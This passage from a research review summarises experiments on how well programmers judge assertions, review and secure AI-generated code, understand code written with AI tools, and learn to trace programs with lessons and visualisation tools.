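Kaufman and colleagues then asked ten more programmers to think aloud while judging assertions for the five functions in the table above. Seven were professionals, and nine had programmed for more than five years. Each judged three wrong assertions and two correct ones, each with an accurate comment beside it. The researchers identified five strategies, some of which involve tracing.

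| Strategy | What the person does | Is it tracing? |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing clauses | Matches each part of the assertion with part of the description or function | No |
| Walking through the logic | Follows the data through the assertion | Partly, since it needs no particular values |
| Positive example | Works through a case in which the assertion passes | Yes |
| Negative example | Works through a case in which the assertion fails | Yes |
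| Intuition | Decides that it looks right or wrong | No |

Participants thought an assertion was wrong in 29 of the 50 judgements, and in 18 of those they used a negative example. In 14 of the 18, they already suspected a fault and used the example to confirm it. One participant felt that an assertion "doesn't look right" and only then worked through a case. Participants less often searched for a counterexample to an assertion that seemed fine, although one did say "let me think if I can break this". Like the experts in Détienne and Soloway's study, they mostly traced when something already looked odd, and little about the wrong assertion for `common` looks odd.

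Comparing the assertion with the description clause by clause worked well when the fault was a missing requirement. One wrong assertion for `any_int` left out the condition that all the inputs must be whole numbers, and a participant found the omission this way. The same method is likely to fail on `common`, because the description asks for sorted, unique, shared numbers and the wrong assertion has a part that seems to match each of those words.

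People used intuition in 12 judgements and got 7 of them wrong, compared with 4 of the other 38. Intuition may not have caused the mistakes, because people probably fell back on it when they could not work out the answer. Using more strategies did not make a judgement more likely to be right.

The ten participants in the think-aloud study got 39 of their 50 judgements right, or 78%. People in the main experiment would have averaged about 56% on the same mix of assertions. Some of the difference may be chance, and the ten may have been more skilled, or more careful because a researcher was listening. Explaining a verdict aloud may also improve it, in which case the participants reviewed better than they normally would.

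Times from the main experiment fit the idea that reviewers first suspect a fault and then spend extra time confirming it. People took 123 seconds on average to reject a wrong assertion and 97 seconds to accept one. For correct assertions, they took about the same time whether they judged them rightly or wrongly. If the extra time does go into confirming faults people have already noticed, telling everyone to slow down would achieve little.

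### Why experience made no visible difference

Neither programming experience, Python expertise, practice in writing assertions nor use of language models predicted accuracy in the main experiment. Kaufman and colleagues suggest that programmers at every level could benefit from help in reading assertions. They may be right, but the null result is weaker evidence than it seems.

The analysis covered about 720 judgements, or roughly eight per person, which is too few to measure anyone's ability well. Someone who would be right 61% of the time in the long run could easily score anything from three to seven out of eight. If people's true accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points (an invented but reasonable figure), only about a quarter of the variation in their scores would reflect ability. A true correlation of 0.4 between experience and ability would then appear as about 0.2,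 and with 86 people, researchers would detect a correlation that small less than half the time.

The participants also had a limited range of experience. Their average age was 27, nobody was older than 42, and everyone had to be able to read Python. So the result is decent evidence against a very strong link between experience and accuracy among working programmers, but it can't show that beginners judge assertions as well as experts do.

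The experiment by Kaufman and colleagues provides even less evidence about tracing, because they did not test how well participants could trace. Years of experience are a poor substitute for a tracing score, particularly in a group where most people can probably trace short functions. We don't know whether the better tracers rejected more of the wrong assertions.

### Explanations that raise confidence

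Models usually explain the code they write, and Kaufman and colleagues originally designed their experiment to test whether these explanations help. Each assertion appeared either alone or with one of four kinds of comment: accurate, too strict, too loose, or wrong in both directions. For example, the too-loose comment on the correct assertion about `common` described the result as sorted and containing shared numbers, but left out that it has no repeats.

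Even accurate comments did not improve people's judgement, contrary to the researchers' prediction, and people took about 20 seconds longer with them than with no comment. Comments that were too loose may have made people's judgement worse. People judged 54% of assertions correctly with loose comments, compared with 63% with no comment, while their average confidence rose from 3.99 to 4.25. The evidence for the rise in confidence is stronger. The drop in accuracy could be due to chance, but accuracy was also lower with loose comments than with accurate ones, and that difference was statistically significant.

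An explanation can also affect how much of a model's code people use. In *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (Li, Treude and Turel, 2025), 173 programmers attempted a JavaScript problem alone, then received a model's solution to help them improve their own. Half the solutions had comments. Participants submitted code closer to the model's when it had comments, whatever their level of expertise. Borrowing from a good solution is sensible, so this doesn't measure false acceptance. Together with the findings on confidence, though, it suggests that explanations make code more persuasive to experienced programmers without making them better at judging it.

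Reviewers can also get help from a model-written review, which they read alongside the code. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) summarises a controlled study in which expert developers given such reviews found more of the minor problems but no more of the serious ones. They also did not save time or feel more confident. The model's review drew their attention to what it covered, which is useful only if it covers the important faults.

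### Telling reviewers that a model wrote it

Zi and colleagues suspected that automation bias led their students to accept incorrect code. If professional reviewers have the same bias, they should be more lenient when they believe a machine wrote the code. Two groups of researchers have recently tested this by giving professionals identical code with different labels for who wrote it. Neither group found signs of leniency, but they did not measure whether the reviewers found the faults.

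In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. People wrote all the code before ChatGPT existed. The researchers planted faults and labelled some passages as the work of an invented tool, CodeForgeAI. Each passage carried the label for some participants and not for others.

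Participants looked at labelled passages for longer. The difference was negligible for very short or simple code, but it reached about 15 seconds, or 60%, for a complicated passage of 25 lines. The researchers measured thoroughness by the length of the jumps between the eyes' resting points, because short jumps suggest line-by-line reading and long ones suggest skimming. The label did not affect the length of these jumps. Many participants said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly, but by this measure they had only spent more time on it.

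Participants may have spent the extra time because of the request shown with the code, rather than because the code was attributed to AI. Each label included the request that had supposedly produced the code, and unlabelled passages had nothing equivalent. Fourteen of the 32 participants said they used the request, some as a requirement to check the code against and others as documentation. One software engineer's eyes moved repeatedly between the request and the code. People might do the same with a requirement written by a colleague. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have to show the request with both kinds of passage and change only the author's name.

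The longer looks are not evidence of better review, because Khojah and colleagues did not score who found the planted faults, and they told participants that their performance would not be assessed. Participants who trusted AI more tended to check labelled code for style and readability, while those who trusted it less concentrated on whether the logic was right. If that carries over to ordinary work, people who trust the model would be the most likely to miss a logical fault, even though they spend just as long on the code.

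Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test, reported in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*. At Microsoft, 447 software engineers each reviewed four pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. Each piece came with a label giving its author's rank and a short message about whether the author had used AI. The message about AI use had no detectable effect on how engineers rated the code or its author, or on how many comments they left. But engineers rated identical code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when it seemed to come from a junior colleague.

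Nearly all of these engineers used AI to write code, which may be why the label made no difference to them. Butler and colleagues cite research at a Chinese technology company where reviewers who had not adopted AI rated AI-assisted colleagues as less competent, while those who had adopted it did not. They also cite an experiment from before language models in which engineers rejected patches more often when the patches were labeled as machine-written. Since labels have sometimes made professionals harsher and sometimes made no difference, these findings weaken the case that professionals accept faulty code because a machine wrote it, though they could still trust polished-looking code from any source.

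Butler and colleagues did not report how many of the planted bugs the engineers found, but some engineers may have missed bugs. Comments were optional at first, and some engineers left none even on code that contained bugs, so the researchers later required at least one comment per review.

### Looking for security flaws

At work, reviewers search whole programs without knowing how many faults they contain. A search found no experiments from 2025 or 2026 that gave professionals complete AI-generated programs and reported both the share of real faults they found and the number of false alarms they raised. The closest evidence comes from people who built software with an AI model and had to notice security flaws as they worked.

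For *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) watched 14 professionals with one to five years of experience complete small tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The instructions did not mention security. None of the participants mentioned security in their first request to the model, even though the researchers had just interviewed them about it. Only two noticed a security problem on their own.

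One of the two participants was adding a feature that lets people update their profiles. The model's code took the user's identity from the request itself, so if Ana sent a request with Ben's ID, the code would update Ben's profile. A reviewer could correctly trace the ordinary case, in which Ana sends her own ID, and still miss the flaw, because noticing it requires thinking of a dishonest user. The other participant found a problem by asking the model whether any security concerns remained, rather than by looking for it in the code.

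Two of the 14 participants caught a problem, but this can't be treated as a detection rate. The participants chose between different tasks, the model wrote different code for each of them, and the researchers did not report how many real flaws each person's code contained or how many false alarms they raised. The participants were also trying to finish a task rather than review code, and one said he would not have been satisfied with the same result in his job. Bappy and colleagues found that experience did not predict who caught a problem, but with only two successes, the study could have detected almost no pattern.

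Experience did matter a little in a larger study of writing code. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) asked 159 developers, mostly freelancers, to build part of a website and to pay attention to security. A third worked without AI, a third with the free version of Gemini and a third with the paid version. The table shows how many of the working programs had each of five flaws.

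| Flaw | Without AI | With Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Another site can send requests in a user's name | 96% | 95% |
| The program does not check its input properly | 83% | 84% |
| Text from a user can run as code on the page | 79% | 76% |
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 19% |
| Text from a user can change a database command | 21% | 11% |

The developers who used Gemini submitted programs with many flaws that they had not noticed or had not fixed. Those who wrote all the code themselves left in the three most common flaws about as often, so the cause seems to be not knowing what to look for more than misplaced trust in a model.

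More experienced programmers produced somewhat more secure code. The correlation was 0.2, so experience accounted for about 4% of the variation in security scores. After allowing for other factors, an increase in experience of one standard deviation raised the odds of avoiding a flaw by 43% according to the text of Jost and colleagues' paper, but by 23% according to their table. Previous security experience made no clear difference. Eleven of the developers who used Gemini said they had relied on their own knowledge to check its output, which could be part of the reason experience helped. This explanation is unconfirmed because Jost and colleagues did not test whether experience mattered more for the people who had AI-generated code to check.

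Scoring people's work with tests they cannot see would better measure what they miss. In *Helpful or Harmful?*, Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026) plan to do this with 60 freelancers, who will repair vulnerable programs with and without a model's help. Participants can run a visible set of tests as often as they like, and a hidden set then checks whether the vulnerability is gone. The researchers call a repair a fake fix if it passes the visible tests of the program's ordinary functions but fails a security test. They expect more fake fixes when people use a model. In a pilot with eight doctoral students, two of the 16 repairs done by hand were fake fixes, as were none of the 16 done with a model, but these numbers are too small to mean much either way.

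## Experiments on how well people understand code they had an AI write

People find faults fastest in code they wrote themselves, a little more slowly in code they made with an AI chat, and much more slowly in code they have never seen. Familiarity with the code seems to explain most of this difference, because the same people, with the same tracing skill, searched all three kinds. Other experiments tested what people learn while an AI helps them. Two found a clear loss of understanding and two did not, partly because they tested different things.

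### Searching three kinds of code

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) analysed results from 35 students, academics and professional developers who knew at least basic Java. Each person had three small tasks: removing the last line break from a piece of text, turning a percentage into a grade, and calculating an invoice. They solved one task alone and one with an AI chat, and only read the description of the third. The researchers varied which task went with which condition so that an easy task would not favour one condition.

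The chat used Qwen3-32B, a model well behind current ones. In ten trials, it never solved the grade task on the first attempt from the description alone, so some participants had to correct its code or ask again. The researchers tested each program and sent back any that failed. Participants did not yet know that they would have to search the code for faults, so they had no reason to memorise it.

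The researchers then put four mutations into each program a participant had made, and five into a ready-made program that the participant had not seen. Participants had to mark the mutations using only the code, the task description and an example.

| | Own code | Code made with the chat | Unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutations found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent on the program | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
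| Estimated time per mutation found | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |
| Wrong markings | 3 of 127 | 4 of 116 | 17 of 134 |

The estimated times come from a statistical model that allows for differences between people and tasks. People took about 2.7 times as long per mutation on unseen code as on their own code, and about twice as long as on code made with the chat. They took 22% less time per mutation on their own code than on chat code, but this difference is less certain, with a plausible range of 1% to 38%.

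The percentages may exaggerate how much harder it was to find faults in unseen code. The markings work out to an average of 3.5 faults correctly found in people's own code, 3.2 in chat code and 3.3 in unseen code. The unseen program has the lowest percentage because it contained five planted faults instead of four, and some people may have stopped after finding four. The longer times and larger share of wrong markings are better evidence that unseen code was harder.

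### What memory contributes

Reviewers usually read code that someone else wrote, so the unseen program is the closest of the three to ordinary review. Judging it also depends most on tracing. Oertel and colleagues reason that people who have never seen a program must trace it and check it against the description, while its author can also compare it with what they remember writing.

One kind of mutation in the experiment changed an "else if" to an "if". The invented Python function below shows the effect. Its second `if` was originally an `elif`, Python's form of "else if".

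```python
def grade(score):
    result = "C"
    if score >= 90:
        result = "A"
    if score >= 80:
        result = "B"
    return result
```

| Score | `result` after the first test | `result` after the second test | Correct grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | A | **B** | A |
| 85 | C | B | B |
| 70 | C | C | C |

For a score of 95, `elif` would skip the second test, but `if` runs it and replaces the A with a B. Someone who wrote the function may remember typing `elif` and notice the change without thinking about any score. Anyone else has to see that the two tests overlap, or trace the function on a score of 90 or more, because both versions return the same grade for lower scores such as 85 or 70.

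Participants said afterwards whether they had found each mutation by remembering the original code. They said they had for 59.3% of the mutations they found in their own code and 34.3% of those they found in chat code. By a rough calculation, people reviewing their own code found about 52% of all the mutations from memory and another 36% in other ways. That 36% is about three-quarters of the 48% they did not find from memory.

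| | Own code | Chat code | Unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found from memory | 52% | 27% | – |
| Found in other ways | 36% | 53% | 67% |
| Share found of those not found from memory | 76% | 72% | 67% |

The gap between own and unseen code shrinks from about 22 percentage points to 9. This is approximate, because people may misjudge how they found a mutation, and the mutations they did not remember may have been the harder ones. But it suggests that people searched all three programs about equally well when memory didn't help.

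Memory helped because the researchers had altered code that used to work. When a model makes its own mistake, the fault is there from the start, so a person who remembers the line remembers the faulty version. Familiarity could then make the fault harder to see, as Détienne expected of people reading their own programs. The 80% figure for chat code is therefore a poor guide to how many of a model's own mistakes people would catch.

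The result for unseen code is a better guide, though it probably overstates how well people review code. Participants knew there were faults to find, and each program was a single short method. Every program had a fault, so the experiment could not measure how often people accept a faulty program as correct.

A model had also written the unseen program in two of the three tasks. One participant said human-written code was easier to understand and gave the unseen program as an example, although a model had written it.

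### Proficiency and years of experience

Participants rated their general coding proficiency from 1 to 5. Each extra point was associated with about 37% less time per mutation, so two points would be associated with about 61% less. That is almost the same as the difference between unseen code and a person's own. Ability seems to matter a good deal, even though familiarity explains the differences between the three programs.

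Each extra year of professional experience was associated with about 5% more time per mutation. This does not show that experience makes people worse at finding faults, because the model compares people who gave themselves the same proficiency rating. A developer with ten years of experience who rates their skill no higher than a student does may be unusually weak or unusually modest. The association was not statistically clear in a second analysis that covered only own code and chat code and included people's ratings of how well they understood their solutions. Experience did not predict accuracy in the experiment on judging assertions either.

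Oertel and colleagues used self-rated proficiency and did not test tracing separately. People who rate themselves highly may trace well, know more patterns, read Java faster or give up less easily, and it is unclear which of these helped.

### Cognitive debt

Programmers use the term "technical debt" for shortcuts in code that save time now but add work later. Cognitive debt extends the idea to understanding. A person who accepts code they don't understand may have to learn how it works later, when they need to correct or extend it.

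Researchers use the term in several ways. Oertel and colleagues use it to mean that a person does not understand a system well enough for a particular task. They say *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) uses it for a team's loss of shared understanding of its system. Others mean a decline in people's mental effort or skill. The difference matters for review because someone who does not understand one program can catch up by reading it, but someone who has become worse at tracing code will struggle with every program.

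The debt in the Java experiment was small and concerned particular programs. The chat saved people about ten minutes of programming on average, but they then spent about half a minute longer searching the result for mutations and missed slightly more of them. In important software, the harm from the extra misses could far outweigh the time saved.

People did not always notice that they understood the generated code less well than their own. Of the 33 who rated their understanding of both programs, 18 gave the same rating for each, and 12 said they understood their own code better. Ten said they had checked the generated code only superficially, including one who described the process as "tests pass, zap, done". Those who kept more of the model's code, or copied more of the task description into their requests, took longer to find mutations. Relying on the chat may have led them to learn less,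 or weaker programmers may have relied on it more.

### What people learn while an AI helps

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment in which 52 programmers completed two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Trio lets a program do several things at once, such as printing a timer while other functions run. Half the participants, chosen at random, could use a GPT-4o chat assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

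The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. Anthropic, which supported the research, gives the averages as 50% with AI and 67% without. The AI group was not clearly faster, partly because some people spent several minutes writing requests to the AI. The gap in scores was largest on questions about debugging and smallest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin suggest that the group without AI learned debugging by making mistakes. A typical member of that group ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group.

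In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students each built a website for a variant of noughts and crosses. Half worked with an agent that edited their files. The other half had a chatbot that had no access to their code and was instructed to give only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write most of the code themselves. The students then answered questions about their own websites while seeing only short extracts of the code.

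| Question | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent extracts is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this extract for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this extract changed? | 74% | 75% |

The second question had two options, so agent users did little better on it than guessing. However, they had produced more accurate websites, and the two groups did about equally well when everyone had to add features without an agent. An analysis of the scores suggests that agent users benefited from starting with better code but lost that advantage because they understood the code less.

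Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025), in *Faster but Not Wiser*, found no clear loss of understanding from using GitHub Copilot, which can suggest code as a person types and answer questions in a chat. Fifteen graduate students added features to an existing web application of 3,818 lines, first without Copilot and then with it. With Copilot, they passed an average of 7.2 of 13 tests, up from 4.2. Their average score on questions about the existing code went from 52% to 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

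In *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding* (Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), students also worked on an existing web application, this one with more than 200 files. The 21 students analysed first added a registration feature, some with ChatGPT and others with only ordinary web searches. They all then added a login feature without outside help. After each task, they sketched how the parts of the system fitted together and answered multiple-choice questions about it. Oertel and colleagues summarise the result as no major difference in comprehension between students with and without AI.

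### Why the results differ

The experiments tested people's understanding of different things. The gaps were widest when Balepur and colleagues asked students about code that one group had mostly written themselves and the other had not. Shen and Tamkin asked about a library that the group without AI had to work out largely for itself. In the other two experiments, the questions were mainly about a large program that existed before the experiment began. Writing a small feature by hand teaches people about the files they have to open, but may teach them little about the rest of the program.

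| Experiment | Comparison | What the test covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | AI chat or no AI | A new library | About 15 points lower with AI |
| Balepur and colleagues | Agent or limited chatbot | The student's own website | Lower with the agent on three of four kinds of question |
| Qiao and colleagues | Copilot or no AI | An existing program | 4 points lower with AI, possibly chance |
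| Alakmeh and colleagues | ChatGPT or no AI | An existing program | No major difference |

The two experiments without a clear effect were also too small to rule one out. If students' two scores in Qiao's experiment had a correlation of about 0.5, the results would be compatible with anything from a loss of 15 percentage points to a gain of 7, which includes a loss as large as the one Shen and Tamkin found. An experiment with 21 people in two groups, like Alakmeh's, would detect an effect of that size only about a third of the time.

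Qiao's result is harder to interpret because everyone used Copilot second, after half an hour of work on the same application. That practice should have raised the second score, so it may have hidden some loss of understanding. Tiredness could have lowered the score.

Understanding also varied widely with how people used AI. Shen and Tamkin sorted the AI group by behaviour and found that people who asked only conceptual questions, or asked for explanations along with the code, averaged 65% to 86% on the quiz. Those who had the AI write or debug the code averaged 24% to 39%. In Qiao's experiment, the students who understood more looked back at code 4.7 times as often as the others after writing it. The groups were very small, and people chose how to work. Checking code may improve understanding, but students who already understand the code may also find it easier to check.

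Alakmeh and colleagues describe three types of developer. Self-sufficient developers understood the work and did it themselves, "understanding-gated" developers made their own plan but relied on AI to carry it out, and "AI-steered" developers finished quickly with AI but understood little. The types are a useful description but weak evidence that relying on AI reduces understanding, because the researchers defined them partly by what people understood.

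### Checking the app instead of the code

These experiments used older tools than people use now, and only Balepur and colleagues tested an agent. Agents may reduce understanding further by giving people less reason to open the code. Schutz, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *The Vibe Paradox*, observed this change in 11 people recruited through a university. Each had one 20-minute session with GitHub Copilot's chat and another with Cursor's coding agent, working on their own project in one session and an unfamiliar web application in the other.

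Participants asked the chat how the code worked and read the code to check changes, but with the agent they described what the app should do and then tried it out. Trying out an app is not tracing, because the computer runs the code. The person testing still has to choose the inputs. If the app used `largest`, they would miss the fault in `largest` unless they entered a list containing only negative numbers. A laboratory study of eleven people can't show how often professionals read code at work.

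Schutz and colleagues also recorded participants' brain activity with electroencephalography (EEG), which uses electrodes on the scalp. They concluded that people using the agent were indifferent to the outcome, even on their own projects, and that the agent did not reduce their mental effort. The conclusion about indifference is especially tentative because only five people used the agent on their own project, and the headset failed to record a usable signal from two of them. The researchers did not test how well participants understood the code, so the recordings cannot show whether less interest led to less understanding.

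### Familiarity more than tracing skill

Tracing skill is unlikely to explain the differences between conditions in these experiments. Oertel and colleagues compared the same people across three programs, and those people wouldn't have become worse at tracing by the third. Shen and Tamkin assigned people to groups at random, so the groups should have started with similar tracing skill, and using a chat for at most 35 minutes is unlikely to have reduced it. The conditions differed in how much people knew about a particular program or library.

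The results on individual questions mostly fit this explanation. Agent users in Balepur's experiment were worst at recognising their own code, and tracing skill would not help with that. When they could see the relevant extract, they did as well as chatbot users at predicting the effect of a change, which is the question closest to tracing. Balepur and colleagues suggest that this question may have been too easy, but both groups got about a quarter of the answers wrong, so there was room for a difference. The result for explaining an extract fits less well, because agent users did worse even with the code in front of them.

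Tracing can also depend on familiarity with a library. Shen and Tamkin's quiz tested whether people could work out when each of several tasks starts and finishes, which is a form of tracing that requires a notional machine that includes Trio's rules. Someone who let the AI write the code may trace ordinary Python well and still get Trio wrong. A general tracing test would miss that weakness, which a reviewer could have whenever a model uses an unfamiliar library.

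Tracing ability may help explain why some people understand AI-written code better than others. In Balepur's experiment, students who scored higher on a 12-question quiz beforehand understood their websites better, whichever tool they used. Three of the questions were labelled as tracing, but two of those were about HTML and CSS, which set a page's structure and appearance. Only the third, on JavaScript, could involve following a program's steps, for example by asking what a loop prints. The researchers used the total score, so the result shows that general knowledge of web programming helps but provides almost no evidence about tracing in particular.

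None of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether relying on AI for months weakens people's ability to trace code. They also don't show whether tracing matters more when people can't rely on remembering the code. If it does, tracing scores should better predict how quickly people find faults in unseen code than in their own. Oertel and colleagues estimated one overall effect of proficiency for all three programs. Other researchers could use their published data to check whether self-rated proficiency mattered more for the unseen program, but testing the prediction properly would require giving participants a tracing test first.

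## Experiments that teach tracing or show the program running

Short lessons probably make novices better at tracing, but the trials were small, and the researchers did not check whether students then found more faults in other people's code. Tools that run a program help by having the computer do the tracing. In one small experiment, everyone who misjudged AI-generated code or ran out of time was working without a live display of its values. Even with such tools, people often tried too few inputs or drew the wrong conclusion from a correct output.

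### Watching a run and performing one

Python Tutor and Jeliot are visual execution simulations that show a program running. In Python Tutor, the learner enters code and presses a button to run it one step at a time. An arrow marks the current line, and a diagram shows the value of every variable. When `largest` runs on [3, 7, 2], the learner sees `best` change from 0 to 3 and then to 7. The learner can also step backwards or drag a slider to any moment in the run. Jeliot shows Java programs running in smaller steps, with values moving across the screen from the variables into a calculation and back.

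UUhistle, which the researcher Juha Sorva helped build, can have the learner carry out the program's steps instead of the computer. The table compares it with Python Tutor when `n` is 7 and `best` is 3.

| What has to happen | In Python Tutor | In UUhistle |
|---|---|---|
| Find the values of `n` and `best` | Both are already on the screen | The learner drags each value into the comparison |
| Work out whether 7 > 3 | The computer does it out of sight | The learner carries out the comparison |
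| Go to the right line | The arrow moves when the learner presses the button | The learner picks the line |
| Change `best` | 3 turns into 7 | The learner drags 7 into `best` |

A learner can step through a whole program in Python Tutor without predicting anything. In UUhistle, a learner who thinks that `best` changes regardless of the comparison's result will make a wrong move and find out at once.

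*Comprehension First* (Nelson, Xie and Ko, 2017) describes PLTutor, a tool that falls between these designs. It plays a fixed series of JavaScript programs, but at some points it hides a value for the learner to fill in. It also breaks single expressions into steps that use the stack, where the computer keeps temporary values. Here is how it handles `x == 0`, which checks whether `x` equals 0, when `x` is 0.

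| Highlighted code | Instruction | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `x` | Look up `x` and put its value on the stack | 0 |
| `0` | Put 0 on the stack | 0, 0 |
| `==` | Take both values off, compare them and put back the result | true |

These steps come from the interpreter, the program that turns code into instructions the computer can carry out. Nelson and colleagues argue that being able to trace a language means knowing every path through its interpreter. For example, an `if` with an `else` needs a jump past the `else` part, which a plain `if` doesn't need. Teachers can use this definition to check whether a course's example programs together cover every path.

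### Do these tools teach tracing?

*A Meta-Study of Algorithm Visualization Effectiveness* (Hundhausen, Douglas and Stasko, 2002) reviewed 24 experiments on software that illustrates how algorithms work, for instance by drawing a list as bars and swapping them as the program sorts. The results were mixed. The main conclusion was that how students used the software mattered more than what it showed them, which gives some support to having learners do something rather than only watch.

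*A review of generic program visualization systems for introductory programming education* (Sorva, Karavirta and Malmi, 2013) covers tools closer to tracing, including Jeliot and UUhistle. The evaluations in the review mostly supported using such tools with beginners. But there was too little research to tell how much it matters whether learners watch a program run, answer questions about the run or carry out the steps themselves.

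Nelson and colleagues tested PLTutor on students starting a university programming course. They randomly assigned some to PLTutor, which never asks learners to write code, and others to a tutorial from the teaching website Codecademy, which has them write code throughout. Each group used its tutorial for four hours and 20 minutes in a one-day workshop and took a 27-question programming test before and after.

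| | PLTutor | Codecademy |
|---|---|---|
| Students analysed | 18 | 19 |
| Average score before | 6.6 | 8.3 |
| Average score after | 10.5 | 10.7 |
| Average gain | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| Average mark in the course's midterm exam | 77 | 76 |

The PLTutor group gained about 1.5 points more. Dividing this difference by the standard deviation of the scores gives an effect size, called Cohen's d, of 0.40, which is between the conventional marks for a small and a medium effect. With so few students, the result is compatible with PLTutor being anywhere from about 1 point worse to about 4 points better. The PLTutor group also started lower, and unusually low scores tend to rise on a second test whatever happens in between.

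The results on individual questions are more encouraging. Students who used PLTutor did better on 8 of the 13 tracing questions, while those who used Codecademy did better on 3 of the 9 code-completion questions. This is roughly what we would expect if students learned what they practised.

Nelson and colleagues used the midterm exam as a rough measure of writing skill, and students who had spent the workshop only reading code averaged almost the same as those who had spent it writing code. Tracing practice may help with writing as much as writing practice does, but it is at least as likely that several weeks of the same course outweighed four hours of either tutorial. They also cite an earlier comparison in which mixing tracing exercises with writing exercises did not improve writing, whereas Lehtinen and colleagues cite studies in which tracing practice did improve it.

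### Tracing with a pencil

Teaching students to keep a written record takes much less time. *An Explicit Strategy to Scaffold Novice Program Tracing* (Xie, Nelson and Ko, 2018) taught students a method in 5 to 10 minutes. They learned to read the question, mark where the program starts, and then follow it line by line while updating a table on paper. Each time the program calls a function, the student draws a new table with a row for each variable. When a value changes, they cross out the old one and write in the new one. When the function finishes, they cross out the whole table.

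Separate tables stop students from mixing up variables that share a name. In one of the test programs, `x` is 2 and `y` is 3 when the program calls `compute(y, x)`. The function has its own variables, also called `x` and `y`, and receives the values in the order given, so inside the function `x` is 3 and `y` is 2. A student who used one table for the whole program would probably get this wrong.

The researchers randomly assigned 13 of 24 students in a first Java course to learn the method and left the other 11 to trace in their own way. All of them then worked out what six programs would print. Those who learned the method averaged 30.0 points out of 36, compared with 24.5 for the others (effect size 0.72).

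That is a large improvement from ten minutes, but the evidence is thin. The difference barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.049), and only because the researchers tested solely for an improvement. A test that allowed for a difference in either direction would give a p-value of about 0.10. The researchers also helped the students who had learned the method apply it to the first problem.

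Ten minutes is too short to teach the rules of Java, so if the result is real, some students trace badly because they try to hold values in their heads, not because they misunderstand the code. That is a problem for using the gap between writing and tracing to predict how well people review code, because a ten-minute lesson could shrink a student's gap without changing much else about the student.

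The method may also have helped students write code. Among the 16 students who reported their midterm marks, those who had learned the method averaged 91.5%, compared with 84.5% for the others. Most of this difference came from the writing questions, because the tracing questions were easier. Students may have used the tables to check their own code, and seven of the eight who had learned the method said they used it in the exam. With only 16 self-reported marks, the difference could easily be due to chance.

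Xie, Loksa and colleagues (2019), in *A theory of instruction for introductory programming skills*, designed a teaching sequence in which students learn first to trace code, then to write correct syntax, then to recognise common patterns in code, and finally to solve problems with those patterns. In an exploratory study of nine novices, those taught in this sequence completed more of the practice exercises, made fewer errors on the final test and showed a better understanding of the code than those given more conventional material. But the sequence changed several things at once, so the better results may have little to do with tracing.

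In all three trials, the researchers measured tracing, writing or general understanding, but did not ask students to find faults in someone else's program, so the trials don't show whether better tracing causes better review. The benefit might not carry over fully to review, because PLTutor and the paper tables both start from a program and an input that the teacher has chosen.

### Running code compared with stepping through it

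Students in these trials had to trace unaided, but reviewers can often run the code. *Evaluating How Novices Utilize Debuggers and Code Execution to Understand Code* (Hassan, Zeng and Zilles, 2024) compared two kinds of help in an exam taken by 421 students on a Python course for people outside computer science and engineering. Each student had to explain the purpose of one short function, drawn at random from eight. The researchers randomly assigned each student one of two tools. One ran the function on any input and showed only the result. The other, Python Tutor, let students step through the function line by line, as programmers do with a debugger.

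Participants who could simply run the function explained it correctly 44.9% of the time, compared with 30.1% for those with Python Tutor. They also tried more inputs, an average of 3.6 versus 2.6. Hassan and colleagues suggest that trying more inputs may matter more than seeing every step. The results fit this explanation, but the experiment did not vary the number of inputs separately.

Stepping became more useful as the functions became more complicated. The researchers measured this by cyclomatic complexity, which counts the separate routes through a piece of code. In their statistical model, the log-odds of success with Python Tutor, relative to running the function, are:

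−1.75 + 0.365 × complexity

Running the function and using Python Tutor work equally well at a complexity of about 4.8. Running the function works better below that, and Python Tutor works better above it. The odds of success with Python Tutor are about half those with running the function at a complexity of 3, and about one and a half times as high at 6. The crossover point is uncertain, and students did better with Python Tutor on the simplest function, contrary to this pattern. That function packed several operations into each line, which the complexity measure does not count.

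Every student had a tool, so this experiment can't show how much either tool improves on reading alone. It does suggest that students still differ widely when a tool does the tracing for them. In the same model, a student whose exam average was 10 points higher had nearly twice the odds of a correct explanation, whichever tool they had.

### Too few inputs, or the wrong ones

Hassan and colleagues also watched 18 students think aloud with both tools available. One function returned True if every number in a list was prime. A student tried an input that gave False, changed it to 7, got True, and answered that the function "returns true if all values are odd". The function had run correctly both times. The table shows which inputs could have exposed the mistake.

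| Input | Result if the function checks for odd numbers | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| [7] | True | True |
| [8] | False | False |
| [9] | True | **False** |
| [2] | False | **True** |

One student jumped to the end of the run in Python Tutor. When the interviewer asked for another try, the student stepped through the code properly and gave the right answer. Another student felt confident enough just to "punch in some numbers", and noticed that a function picked out numbers related to 3 but missed that it also doubled them. Stepping through the code then led the student to notice the doubling.

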